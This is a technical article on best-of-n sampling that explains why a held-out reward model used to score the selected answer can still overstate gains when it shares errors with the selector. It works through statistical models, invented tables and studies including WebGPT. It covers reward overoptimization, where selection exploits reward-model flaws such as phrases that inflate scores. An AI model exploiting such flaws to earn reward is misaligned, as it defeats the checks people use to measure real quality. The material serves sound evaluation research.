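# Held-out reward models as judges of best-of-n outputs, and the errors they share with the selector

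## Choosing the best of n answers and scoring the winner with a second reward model

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, a separate model called a reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques that spend extra computation on each query.

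The reward model that chooses the winner is the selector. Its score for the winner is too high on average, even if its scores for answers in general are right on average. Researchers therefore often score the winner with a second reward model, the evaluator. The evaluator is not used to choose the winner, but it may still make some of the selector's mistakes.

### How a reward model learns to score

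Training starts from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the whole so that preferred answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. If answers A and B to a prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

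P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. For each comparison in the data, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so the comparisons the model gets badly wrong affect its training most.

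A trained reward model approximates the judgments of the people who compared the answers. It makes errors partly because it was trained on a limited number of comparisons and partly because the annotators had biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Its base model, the language model it was built from, had also learned some distinctions well and others poorly before preference training. Each score is therefore true quality (what the score should measure, such as correctness or careful human judgment) plus an error, and the source of that error matters when a second model is used to check the first.

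### Why the selector overrates its own winner

Suppose a language model writes four answers to one prompt. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Answer | True quality | Selector | Evaluator with unrelated errors | Evaluator with similar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The selector's errors are +6, −2, −5 and +1, which sum to zero, so its average score is correct. It picks A, which is better than the average answer but also has the largest positive error. By the selector's scores, choosing A instead of a random answer gained 8 points (13 against an average of 5). The true gain was 2, and choosing B would have gained 4.

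*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. The effect grows with the number of options. If all the answers are equally good, the whole apparent gain from picking the top score is error. When the errors are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, that gain averages 0.85 with three answers, 1.03 with four and 1.77 with sixteen.

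Usually the answers differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the simplest case, in which true quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The real share of the lead is then, on average, the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error, which is half when the two variances are equal.

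Under those assumptions a larger n always helps, though by less than the selector's scores suggest. Gao and colleagues saw something worse in their experiments, where a large reward model played the part of the truth: its score first rose and then fell as selection against a smaller reward model got harder. This is overoptimization, and independent normal noise cannot produce it. It takes errors of another kind, for instance rare answers that are bad and that the selector scores very highly, which a search through more answers is more likely to turn up. (Papers often measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence, a distance between the original distribution of answers and that of the winners. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 4.5 for n = 256.)

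### A second scorer as a test set

The standard way to correct for inflated scores in machine learning is to measure the result on data that played no part in producing it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of tasks. They then measured accuracy on 600 tasks never used for selection. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than that accuracy with 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

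An evaluator for best-of-n applies the same idea to the scorer. In the table, the evaluator with unrelated errors gives answer A a 6. The held-out gain is the rise in this evaluator's average score from a random answer to the winner. Here it is 1 point, while the true gain is 2. The evaluator slightly underestimates the gain on this prompt and would slightly overestimate it on another, but these errors average out over many prompts. OpenAI's WebGPT project scored its best-of-n winners with a separate reward model as early as 2021.

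The choice of reward model for scoring the winners can reverse a ranking of selectors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models as selectors, with n up to 405 on 1,000 prompts. It reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its own winners the highest scores of the three, but a reward model from outside the comparison gave those winners the lowest.

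The analogy with a test set is incomplete, though. Hu and Tang's held-out tasks came with correct answers, while a second reward model provides only its own scores, which contain errors. The evaluator in the last column of the table was also right on average and also had no part in the choice, but it overrates A much as the selector does, and it reports a gain of 6. A bigger experiment doesn't fix this. In Hu and Tang's loops, the overestimate came from chance in a small sample, so it shrank as the sample grew. If two reward models both overrate long answers, they do so on every prompt, and testing on ten thousand prompts makes the estimate more precise without removing the shared error.

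### Putting two models' scores on one scale

A further difficulty is that a raw reward score has no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all the scores for that prompt changes no predicted preference. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out. A score of 13 from one model and 6 from another therefore say nothing by themselves about which model rates the answer more highly. (Eisenstein and colleagues, who wanted to combine scores from several models, added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.)

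Subtracting the average score of a prompt's answers removes the constant. This is one reason to measure gains relative to a random answer.

Reward models can differ in the unit of their scores. Under the preference formula, a lead of one point should mean a 73% chance of being preferred, but training makes some models more confident than others, so the same lead can be one point in one model and three in another. Gao and colleagues had this problem because they trained their smaller reward models on all-or-nothing labels, which do not record how close each comparison was. They shifted every model's scores so that the unselected answers averaged zero, set the variance of the model that stood in for the truth to one, and rescaled the smaller models so that their predicted probabilities fitted a set of graded labels.

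A more common method is to standardise the scores by subtracting each reward model's mean on a reference set of answers and dividing by its standard deviation there. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, do this for every reward model in their study, using one shared pool of answers from language models not yet influenced by any reward model. They then calculate the share of the selector's gain that is missing from the evaluator's score, which is one minus the ratio of the evaluator's gain to the selector's. A value of 0 means that the two gains are equal, 1 means that the evaluator's score did not change, and anything above 1 means that it fell. They compute this only when the selector's gain is at least a quarter of a standard deviation, because the ratio is unstable below that.

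Afrin and Shihab (2026) warn in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that standardising each model's scores with one global adjustment does not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt. If those constants are large in one model, they increase its standard deviation and make its gains look small. Models with equal spread can also differ in accuracy, since one model's spread may mostly reflect differences in quality and another's mostly noise.

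Some comparisons are valid even when reward models score on different scales. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answer pairs to label, and scores the resulting best-of-8 winners with two outside reward models. It divides a method's lead over a rival by the rival's gain over a random answer, so the ratio doesn't depend on the reward model's zero point or unit. Whether scores rise or fall can also be compared without a common scale. In one training run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language model's rating by the reward model that was training it rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The paper fitted the two ratings separately, so their values can't be compared directly.

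### How separate the evaluator can be

"Held-out" covers a wide range of arrangements, and they leave very different things in common between selector and evaluator.

The smallest step toward a separate judge is to score the winner again with the same one. This only makes sense when scores vary between calls, as they do when a language model writes out a verdict with some randomness. An ordinary reward model returns the same number every time. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies the random case. With three scores per answer, one can choose the winner using two of them, evaluate it with the third, and repeat with each score held out in turn. The paper proves that a fixed table of K scores per answer allows an exactly unbiased estimate only if the selector uses fewer than K of them; a selector that uses all K needs one new score for its winner. The estimate is unbiased only for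 the judge's own average score, so if the judge overrates long answers on average, the estimate does too.

Using a second fine-tuning seed separates the two reward models slightly more. Developers start from the same base model and preference data and repeat just the last stage of training with different random choices, so the two models differ only in the effects of those choices.

Training the selector and the judge on separate data removes more of the error they share. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) divided their comparisons in half and trained a set of reward models on each half. They used one set to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to earn higher scores, and the other set to check the result. With this split, quirks of particular comparisons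 no longer affect both sets. The two halves still share the same annotators, instructions, and kinds of prompts and answers, and, as Eisenstein and colleagues observe, the base models were also trained on the same data.

One can change the base model while keeping the preference data by repeating the pretraining with a new random seed, but this is expensive and few have done it. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, and made five reward models from each language model. They could then compare pairs of reward models that share a base model with pairs that do not. All of the reward models were still trained on the same web text and the same human preferences. For their main evaluations, they used a larger reward model that was also trained on those preferences. Because its errors might be correlated with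 the selectors', they added a judge that was not trained on the preference data.

These steps have no strict order. A data split changes only the comparisons, while a new pretraining seed changes only the base model. Which of the two removes more error is an empirical question.

Most current work uses an evaluator trained on a different dataset or by a different developer, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does. It is then hard to list everything the evaluator still shares with the selector. Developers draw on overlapping web text, reuse public preference datasets and build on a few families of base models, and annotators everywhere may favor tidy formatting. Agreement between evaluators therefore does little to rule out shared errors. Wang and colleagues average two evaluators from one series, built on base models from different companies, that have a correlation of 0.925.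 A correlation that high could arise because both models track quality well or because they have the same blind spots. The residual correlation, which is the correlation between two models' errors once true quality is taken out, would help distinguish these cases, but computing it requires some measure of true quality.

The remaining judges are people and answer keys. For mathematics problems with known solutions, a researcher can count how often the winner is right, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does for best-of-n with n from 8 to 128. An answer key has none of the selector's errors, but it exists only for some tasks and usually covers only the final answer. Human raters can judge more kinds of tasks and more than the final answer, but they are slow and expensive, and raters who resemble the selector's annotators may have the same biases.

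Because of that cost, a held-out reward model is often the only check on a best-of-n result. In the invented example, two evaluators that played no part in choosing the answer reported gains of 1 and 6, when the true gain was 2. With a real evaluator, we see only the reported gain and don't know how much of it is real.

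## How shared errors inflate a held-out score

A small statistical model shows how much an error shared by the selector and the evaluator adds to the average held-out gain.

### Quality, shared error and private error

For each answer to a prompt, let

selector's score = V + C + U₁

evaluator's score = V + C + U₂

V is true quality. C is the shared error, such as extra points that both reward models give to long answers. U₁ and U₂ are the private errors of the selector and the evaluator. The assumptions are that these four quantities vary independently among the answers to a prompt, that each is normally distributed, and that both scores use the same units. This model extends the one-scorer model of Gao and colleagues by splitting the selector's error into a part that the evaluator shares and a part that it doesn't.

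Let s be the standard deviation of the selector's scores, so that s² = Var V + Var C + Var U₁. Let m(n) be the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's selector score is then, on average, s·m(n) higher than a random answer's.

The next step is to divide this lead among its sources. As in the one-scorer model, each contributes in proportion to its variance. An answer that the selector puts x points above average therefore has, on average, quality x·Var V/s² above average, and the shared error accounts for another x·Var C/s² points. The evaluator's private error played no part in the choice, so it averages zero among winners. Setting x to s·m(n) gives the three gains:

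selector's gain = s·m(n)

held-out gain = (Var V + Var C)·m(n)/s

true gain = Var V·m(n)/s

These formulas rest on a statistical result that predates language models. It applies to pairs of measurements ranked by the first, where the second is called the concomitant. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates the theorem and credits it to David and Galambos. For normal pairs, the expected concomitant at a given rank is the second measurement's mean plus the product of the correlation, the second measurement's standard deviation, and the expected value of the first measurement at that rank, in standard units.

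For n = 16, m(n) is about 1.766. If the variances are 0.5 for quality V, 0.2 for shared error C and 0.3 for each private error, then s is 1, and the selector scores the winner an average of 1.77 points above a random answer. Quality accounts for 0.88 of those points, shared error for 0.35 and the selector's private error for 0.53. The evaluator's score includes the quality and shared-error amounts, so the held-out gain is 1.24.

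The selector overstates the true gain by 0.88 points and the held-out evaluator overstates it by 0.35, so using the evaluator removes 60% of the overstatement. The remaining 0.35 points make up 29% of the held-out gain.

The 60% depends only on the errors. The two models' errors have a correlation of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, and 40% of the selector's overstatement survives in the held-out score. The correlation equals the surviving share whenever the models' errors have equal variance and are unrelated to quality. The 29% also depends on how much the answers to a prompt differ in quality. If they differ little, so that Var V is 0.1, the held-out gain with the same two reward models is 0.68 and the true gain is 0.23. Two thirds of the held-out gain is then error, although the correlation between the models' errors is still 0.4. A pair of reward models that works well on one set of prompts can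 therefore mislead on another.

The evaluator's private error doesn't appear in any of the formulas. It means more prompts are needed for a precise average, but it doesn't bias the result. Adding evaluators doesn't remove the bias from shared errors. Afrin and Shihab divide errors the same way for panels of judges: averaging J judges divides the variance of the private part by J and leaves the shared part unchanged. In the example, ten evaluators that all share C with the selector would still give 1.24, with less scatter.

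C does not require shared training examples either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) covers a similar problem in business and public policy. Researchers in these fields fit a model that predicts outcomes, choose the decisions it favors, and use a model again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported such benefits, 53 relied on this method. Some researchers split their data and train separate models to choose and to evaluate. Bastani and colleagues construct cases in which this precaution still allows arbitrarily large false gains, because two models of the same kind can have the same bias. For instance, regularization, a standard protection against overfitting, can pull both models' estimates towards zero where data are scarce. They also simulate assigning refugees to cities, with data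 in which no policy could do better than random assignment. A published algorithm and evaluation method still showed employment gains of about 60%.

### Why a larger n gives no warning

Each of the three gains is a constant multiplied by m(n). With the variances of the example, they grow as follows.

| n | Selector's gain | Held-out gain | True gain | Held-out minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
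| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.64 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.57 |

The held-out gain is 1.4 times the true gain in every row. In general, the ratio is 1 + Var C/Var V, which does not depend on n.

This matters because researchers often look for overoptimization by increasing n and watching for the point where the selector's score keeps rising but the evaluator's levels off or falls. In this model there is no such point. The evaluator's score rises smoothly, along a curve of the same shape, whether it shares a large error with the selector or none. Wang and colleagues measure the share of the selector's gain that is missing from the evaluator's score. That share would be 30% at every n, although 50% of the gain is not real. The growing gap in the last column would reveal the problem, but calculating it requires V, which cannot be separated from C using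 the two models' scores alone.

### Errors that depend on quality

The model assumes that errors have nothing to do with quality, which is often doubtful. If long answers tend to be better and both reward models give too much credit for length, their errors rise with quality. The formulas need only a small change to cover this case. Write e₁ and e₂ for the total errors of the selector and the evaluator. As long as all the quantities are jointly normal,

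held-out gain = Cov(selector, evaluator)·m(n)/s

true gain = Cov(selector, V)·m(n)/s

The second covariance equals Var V + Cov(V, e₁). Subtracting one gain from the other shows that the held-out score overstates the true gain by Cov(selector, e₂)·m(n)/s. This overstatement therefore depends on whether the evaluator overrates the answers that the selector scores highly.

If each model's error still has variance 0.5, the covariance between the two errors is still 0.2, and each error also has a covariance of +0.1 with quality, the true gain at n = 16 is 0.97 and the held-out gain is 1.45. If the covariance with quality is −0.1, as it might be for models that understate the difference between good and bad answers, the gains are 0.79 and 0.99. At −0.2 the held-out score gives the correct average gain even though the models still share errors, because the evaluator understates differences in quality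 by exactly enough to cancel the effect of the shared error.

The covariance form also shows how a held-out score can rank two selectors wrongly. The original selector in the worked example has a true gain of 0.88. A rival whose error is entirely private, with variance 0.4, would have a true gain of 0.93. Since the rival shares no error with the evaluator, its held-out gain would also be 0.93. The original selector's held-out gain is 1.24, so it would rank above the better rival because the evaluator shares some of the original selector's errors.

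Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the same leading term for selection that gives more weight to high-scoring answers without picking only the top one. For small amounts of selection, the human-rated gain is proportional to the covariance between quality and score, divided by the standard deviation of the score. They note that a gain calculated from the reliability of the ratings alone can be wrong when errors are correlated with quality.

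### Where real reward models depart from the model

The formula needs the correlation within prompts, because selection takes place among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language model as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. In the normal model, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures equals its within-prompt correlation with quality. The judge captured 21%, fairly close to the predicted 27% and far below the 47% that the pooled correlation would suggest. The remaining difference is unsurprising, since the judge's coarse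 scale produced ties in 67% of pairwise comparisons, which made its scores far from normal.

Correlations also vary from prompt to prompt. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) applies the normal formula to reward models for individual users' preferences, with the correlation between learned and true reward as the slope of the gain. The correlation was negative for a substantial fraction of queries, so selection should make the answers to those queries worse. This variation alone does not make the ratio of the two gains depend on n, because averaging over prompts only averages the constants in front of m(n). The ratio changes with n when the relation between score, quality and error differs between the top and the middle of the score range.

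Best-of-n depends heavily on that top range. With n = 64, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1% of possible answers nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this range, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that the selector's error is independent of quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, it reaches a plateau. With still heavier tails, very high scores eventually carry almost no information about quality, and the winner becomes no better than a random answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had found a similar division between light and heavy tails. The two open reward models it tested mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but the paper adds that the independence of error and quality "seems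 to be violated in practice".

Whether a held-out evaluator detects this kind of failure depends on which part of the error has the heavy tail. The table gives approximate gains for the worked example when one answer in a hundred contains a phrase that adds six points to its score without changing its quality.

| n | True gain | Held-out gain if only the selector overrates the phrase | Held-out gain if both models overrate it |
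|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.1 |

Only 4% of sets of four answers contain the phrase, but 92% of sets of 256 do, and an answer with the phrase almost always wins. True quality therefore rises at first and then falls as the sets grow. If only the selector has the flaw, the held-out gain also falls, which warns researchers of the problem. If both models have the flaw, the held-out gain climbs faster than before while the answers get worse. A falling held-out score is thus good evidence of overoptimization, but a rising one is weak evidence against it.

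Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in real data, using 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. All six involved a set of programming problems. With one reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With another, any selection reduced correctness, which fell by 17.1 points between n = 1 and n = 32. Failures were rare, but 32 answers are too few to reveal a flaw that occurs once in a thousand.

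Errors can also be larger for bad answers than for good ones, which makes selection dangerous even without heavy tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that both groups have normal scores, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect answer catches up at roughly

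n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, the problem appears at an n of about 23. If the difference in means is 2, it appears at about 270,000, far more samples than best-of-n ordinarily uses. Small changes in a reward model can therefore determine whether the problem appears in practice.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Accuracy declined at larger n in some settings, including mathematics. Gui and colleagues found no reliable decline on two mathematics datasets with up to 256 answers, as long as the reward model's input included the question. The results are compatible because the studies used different models and Yano and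 colleagues searched much larger pools of answers.

Because of these departures, a single correlation cannot determine the whole curve of gain against n. Choi and colleagues add a second coefficient for curvature and approximate the gain as A·√d + B·d, where d is the KL divergence between the selected and the original answers. In the normal model, B is zero. Gao and colleagues had fitted a curve of the same shape to their best-of-n results, with B negative, and it still fit when they extended n from 1,000 to 60,000. In tests on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, the forecast with both terms was more accurate than the one based on A alone. But those tests stop at d = 0.10, below the value of about 0.19 for best-of-2, so they provide little evidence about strong selection.

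The fixed ratio is therefore a baseline for a held-out evaluator, and actual results can be better or worse. All of this evidence concerns how one scorer's errors relate to quality. It does not establish how often two reward models overrate the same rare answers, which determines whether a warning appears in the evaluator's curve.

### Repeated scores from one noisy judge

The shared-error model also applies to the holdout method of Shah and Li, which uses repeated scores from one judge. Variation between calls is private error, and errors that repeat on every call are shared error.

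Here is an invented table with three answers and K = 3 scores for each.

| Answer | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.33 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

X has the highest average, 7, which is 2 points above the average of the whole table. The holdout method chooses three times, each time using two scores to choose and the third to evaluate. X has the highest average on scores 1 and 2, and its score 3 is 5. Y has the highest average on scores 2 and 3, and its score 1 is 6. X has the highest average on scores 3 and 1, and its score 2 is 7. The three held-out scores average 6, which is 1 point above the table average.

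No single table can prove that 6 is closer to the truth than 7. The advantage lies in what happens over many tables. If the scores are independent, the noise in a held-out score has no connection with the choice of winner, so the high and low errors cancel. (The full method can also average over smaller subsets of the answers.)

However, the estimate applies to a selector that uses two scores, while the table contains enough data for one that uses three. Using more scores doesn't always improve the choice. Shah and Li give an example with two answers whose true means are 0 and 0.5, where each score is one point too high or one point too low with equal probability. Choosing on one score gives an average value of 0.375, and choosing on the average of two gives 0.344. The value of the two-score selector is therefore not necessarily a lower limit on the value of the three-score selector.

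The same table cannot give an exactly unbiased value for the three-score selector. Shah and Li prove this by considering scores that are either 0 or 1. The average result of any calculation on K such scores per answer is a polynomial of degree at most K in each answer's mean. For a selector that uses J scores, the chance that an answer wins has degree up to J, and multiplying that chance by the answer's mean raises the degree to as much as J + 1. The calculation's average can therefore match the selector's value in general only if J is smaller than K.

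The holdout estimate is unbiased, but an estimate with a small bias can be closer to the truth on average if it varies less. In simulations with 16 scores per answer, eight answers and winners chosen from sets of four, reusing the selection scores gave a slightly smaller mean squared error than the holdout method when two answers tied for best and the others were worse (0.022 against 0.025). When all the answers were equally good, the holdout method had the smaller error (0.045 against 0.080).

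The guarantee also depends on the scores being independent. Shah and Li tested this by adding the same error to all of an answer's scores in a table, as in the shared-error model. They simulated 40,000 pools of 16 answers, with true means between 0 and 1 and eight scores per answer. They used seven scores to choose the best answer in each set of four and the eighth to evaluate it. The target was the value the selector would reach with independent scores.

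| Correlation between an answer's scores | Held-out estimate minus winners' actual mean | Change in winners' actual mean | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.055 | −0.016 | +0.039 |
| 0.4 | +0.183 | −0.048 | +0.135 |
| 0.8 | +0.307 | −0.072 | +0.236 |

Correlated errors push the estimate up because the held-out score repeats part of the error that made the answer win. They also make the selector choose worse answers, because averaging seven scores removes less of the error. The total bias combines these two effects, so it understates how far the estimate exceeds the value of the chosen answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the estimate exceeds that value by 0.307, while the total bias is 0.236.

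The covariance formula predicts these results closely. With the simulation's variances, it gives excesses of 0.056, 0.184 and 0.308. It also implies that the true gain over a random answer falls from about 0.19 with independent scores to 0.12 at a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, the held-out estimate of the gain is about 0.43.

Dependence between scores inflates the estimated gain only when the shared errors differ from answer to answer. If one round scores every answer higher by the same amount, neither the ranking nor the estimated gain changes. The correlation between scores can't show how large the answer-specific errors are, because good answers should score high every time. Shah and Li suggest randomizing the order of calls and using separate sessions to expose some of the causes. All of their data are synthetic, so how independent a real judge's calls are remains an open question.

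Even when the calls are independent, the method estimates the judge's mean score for the winner, which can differ from human preference. In the worked example, let V + C be the judge's mean score for an answer and let the private errors be the noise of single calls. Selecting on one call and evaluating on another gives a held-out gain of 1.24, which is correct for the judge's mean score, but the true gain is 0.88. Averaging very many calls for the selection would raise the true gain to 1.06 and the held-out gain to 1.48. The held-out gain would still be 1.4 times the true gain, because averaging calls to the same judge reduces only the noise.

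## WebGPT's validation reward model

The usual way to calculate a held-out gain comes from WebGPT, a system that OpenAI built in 2021 to answer open-ended questions by searching the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, collect quotations and write an answer that cites them. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human browsing sessions. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers, trained reward models on them, and used these models as selectors for best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64.

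Each human comparison took about ten minutes, so testing every setting with people would have been expensive. The team instead trained another reward model, with 175 billion parameters, on a separate split of the comparisons and used this "validation" reward model as the evaluator.

WebGPT's reward models started from the language model that had been trained to imitate the browsing sessions. At the largest size, the selector, the evaluator and the model that wrote the answers therefore had a common origin, and the split separated only the comparisons used to train the two reward models.

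### Averaging over every subset

Nakano and colleagues estimate the evaluator's average score for the answer the selector chooses from n new answers. They draw N answers to each question once, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and average the evaluator's score for the selector's choice over every set of n answers from those N. Drawing n new answers for each score would take 64 browsing sessions per score when n = 64.

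There is no need to go through the sets one by one. Sort the answers by the selector's score, from rank 1 (worst) to rank N (best). The answer at rank i wins a set if the set contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(i−1, n−1) such sets among the C(N, n) possible ones. The estimate for one question is therefore

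Σ from i = n to N of [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × (evaluator's score for the answer at rank i),

and the final figure is its average over many questions.

The four invented answers from the first section can serve as an example, with N = 4, n = 2 and the evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the selector's.

| Rank | Answer | Selector's score | Weight | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | −2 | 0 | 1 |
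| 2 | D | 2 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 7 | 2/6 | 11 |
| 4 | A | 13 | 3/6 | 6 |

C wins no pairs, D beats only C, B beats C and D, and A beats all three others. The estimate is (1×2 + 2×11 + 3×6)/6 = 7. A random answer averages 5, so the held-out gain is 2.

With repeated sampling, the same four answers would make two draws of two. If C is drawn with D, and B with A, the winners are D and A, with an average score of 4. Either of the other two pairings gives 8.5, so the result depends on an arbitrary grouping. The weighted sum averages over all three groupings, which leaves the expected value unchanged and can't increase the variance. OpenAI's blog post on the method, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, points out that the same answers can also be used for every n.

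This advantage shrinks as n approaches N because the top answer has a weight of n/N. At n = N, the estimate depends on one answer per question. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 256 answers to each of 100 prompts and used GPT-4 as the evaluator. They found that replacing the selector's first choice with its second could change the results considerably, and proposed averaging the quality of a top fraction of the answers instead.

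Shah and Li, who use the same weights in their holdout method, average the weights of tied answers. Otherwise, the result would depend on the order in which a program stores the answers. This matters for judges that use a coarse scale.

Averaging over subsets does not remove shared errors. Applying the estimator to all the columns of the invented example gives these averages for the winner.

| n | True quality | Evaluator with unrelated errors | Evaluator with similar errors |
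|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 11 |

### The comparison with human preference

Nakano and colleagues compared the validation reward model's predictions with human preferences. Labelers chose between a best-of-n answer and a single answer from the same 175B model. The predicted preference rates were close to the actual rates for n up to 64. At n = 64, labelers preferred the best-of-64 answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points on the reward scale.

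The team then used the validation reward model instead of people to decide how many answers, n, to draw. The same amount of computation can produce many answers from a small model or a few from a large one. The researchers varied the size of the language model and its selector together, varied n, and scored the results. Some selection was generally worth the extra computation, but very large n was not. From the combinations that scored best for the computation they used, the researchers chose three systems for their main evaluations: best-of-4 for the 760M model, best-of-16 for the 13B model and best-of-64 for the 175B model.

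The published check of the evaluator covers only the 175B model. The choice of n for the two smaller models assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate on answers picked by smaller selectors. This may not hold, because an evaluator can overrate answers picked by a selector that makes similar errors, and the 175B evaluator was most similar to the 175B selector. If it overrated that selector's answers, it made large models with many samples look like a better use of compute than they were.

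The paper describes the validation reward model as a good predictor of human preference only when nobody had used reinforcement learning to optimize against a reward model. Reinforcement learning can change a language model far more than best-of-64 does. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the original answers, while the team stopped reinforcement learning on the 175B model at about 12. OpenAI notes that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach even 10, but warns that equal divergences don't mean the same thing for the two methods.

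The selector may also have benefited from training on many answers like the ones it later ranked, since the comparisons came mostly from imitation-trained models and best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues suggest this as a reason why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning, which people preferred to the imitation-trained model only 58% of the time. If the validation split had a similar mix of answers, the evaluator had as little training on unusual answers as the selector did.

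The second limit is that, according to the WebGPT paper, the evaluator should eventually overestimate human preference as n grows, because selecting hard enough on one reward model would also exploit weaknesses in the other. Testing up to n = 64 gives little evidence of when this would happen, because sets of that size seldom contain the rarest flaws.

### How much shared error the check could have missed

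Suppose first that the labelers' preferences are the ground truth. In the worked example of the previous section, the held-out gain is 1.4 times the true gain at every n. An evaluator that overstated WebGPT's gain by this factor would have predicted a preference rate of 74% at n = 64, where the human rate was 68%. With about 230 human comparisons, that gap would be twice the standard error. If the true gain grew with n as in the normal model, the predicted and human rates at n = 4 would be 61% and 58%, and detecting the difference would take about a thousand comparisons. The agreement at n = 64 is therefore reasonable evidence against a large overstatement, while agreement at n = 4 adds little. An overstatement of 10% would change the prediction at n = 64 by less than two percentage points and could easily go unnoticed.

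The predicted gain could also be right because the evaluator understated differences in quality by enough to cancel an error it shared with the selector, as in the previous section. The errors might not cancel for a new selector or for reinforcement learning. WebGPT used the evaluator only in cases without reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this concern. If the evaluator's predictions were too high in cases with reinforcement learning, which seems likely, the two reward models shared weaknesses that best-of-64 selection was too weak to expose.

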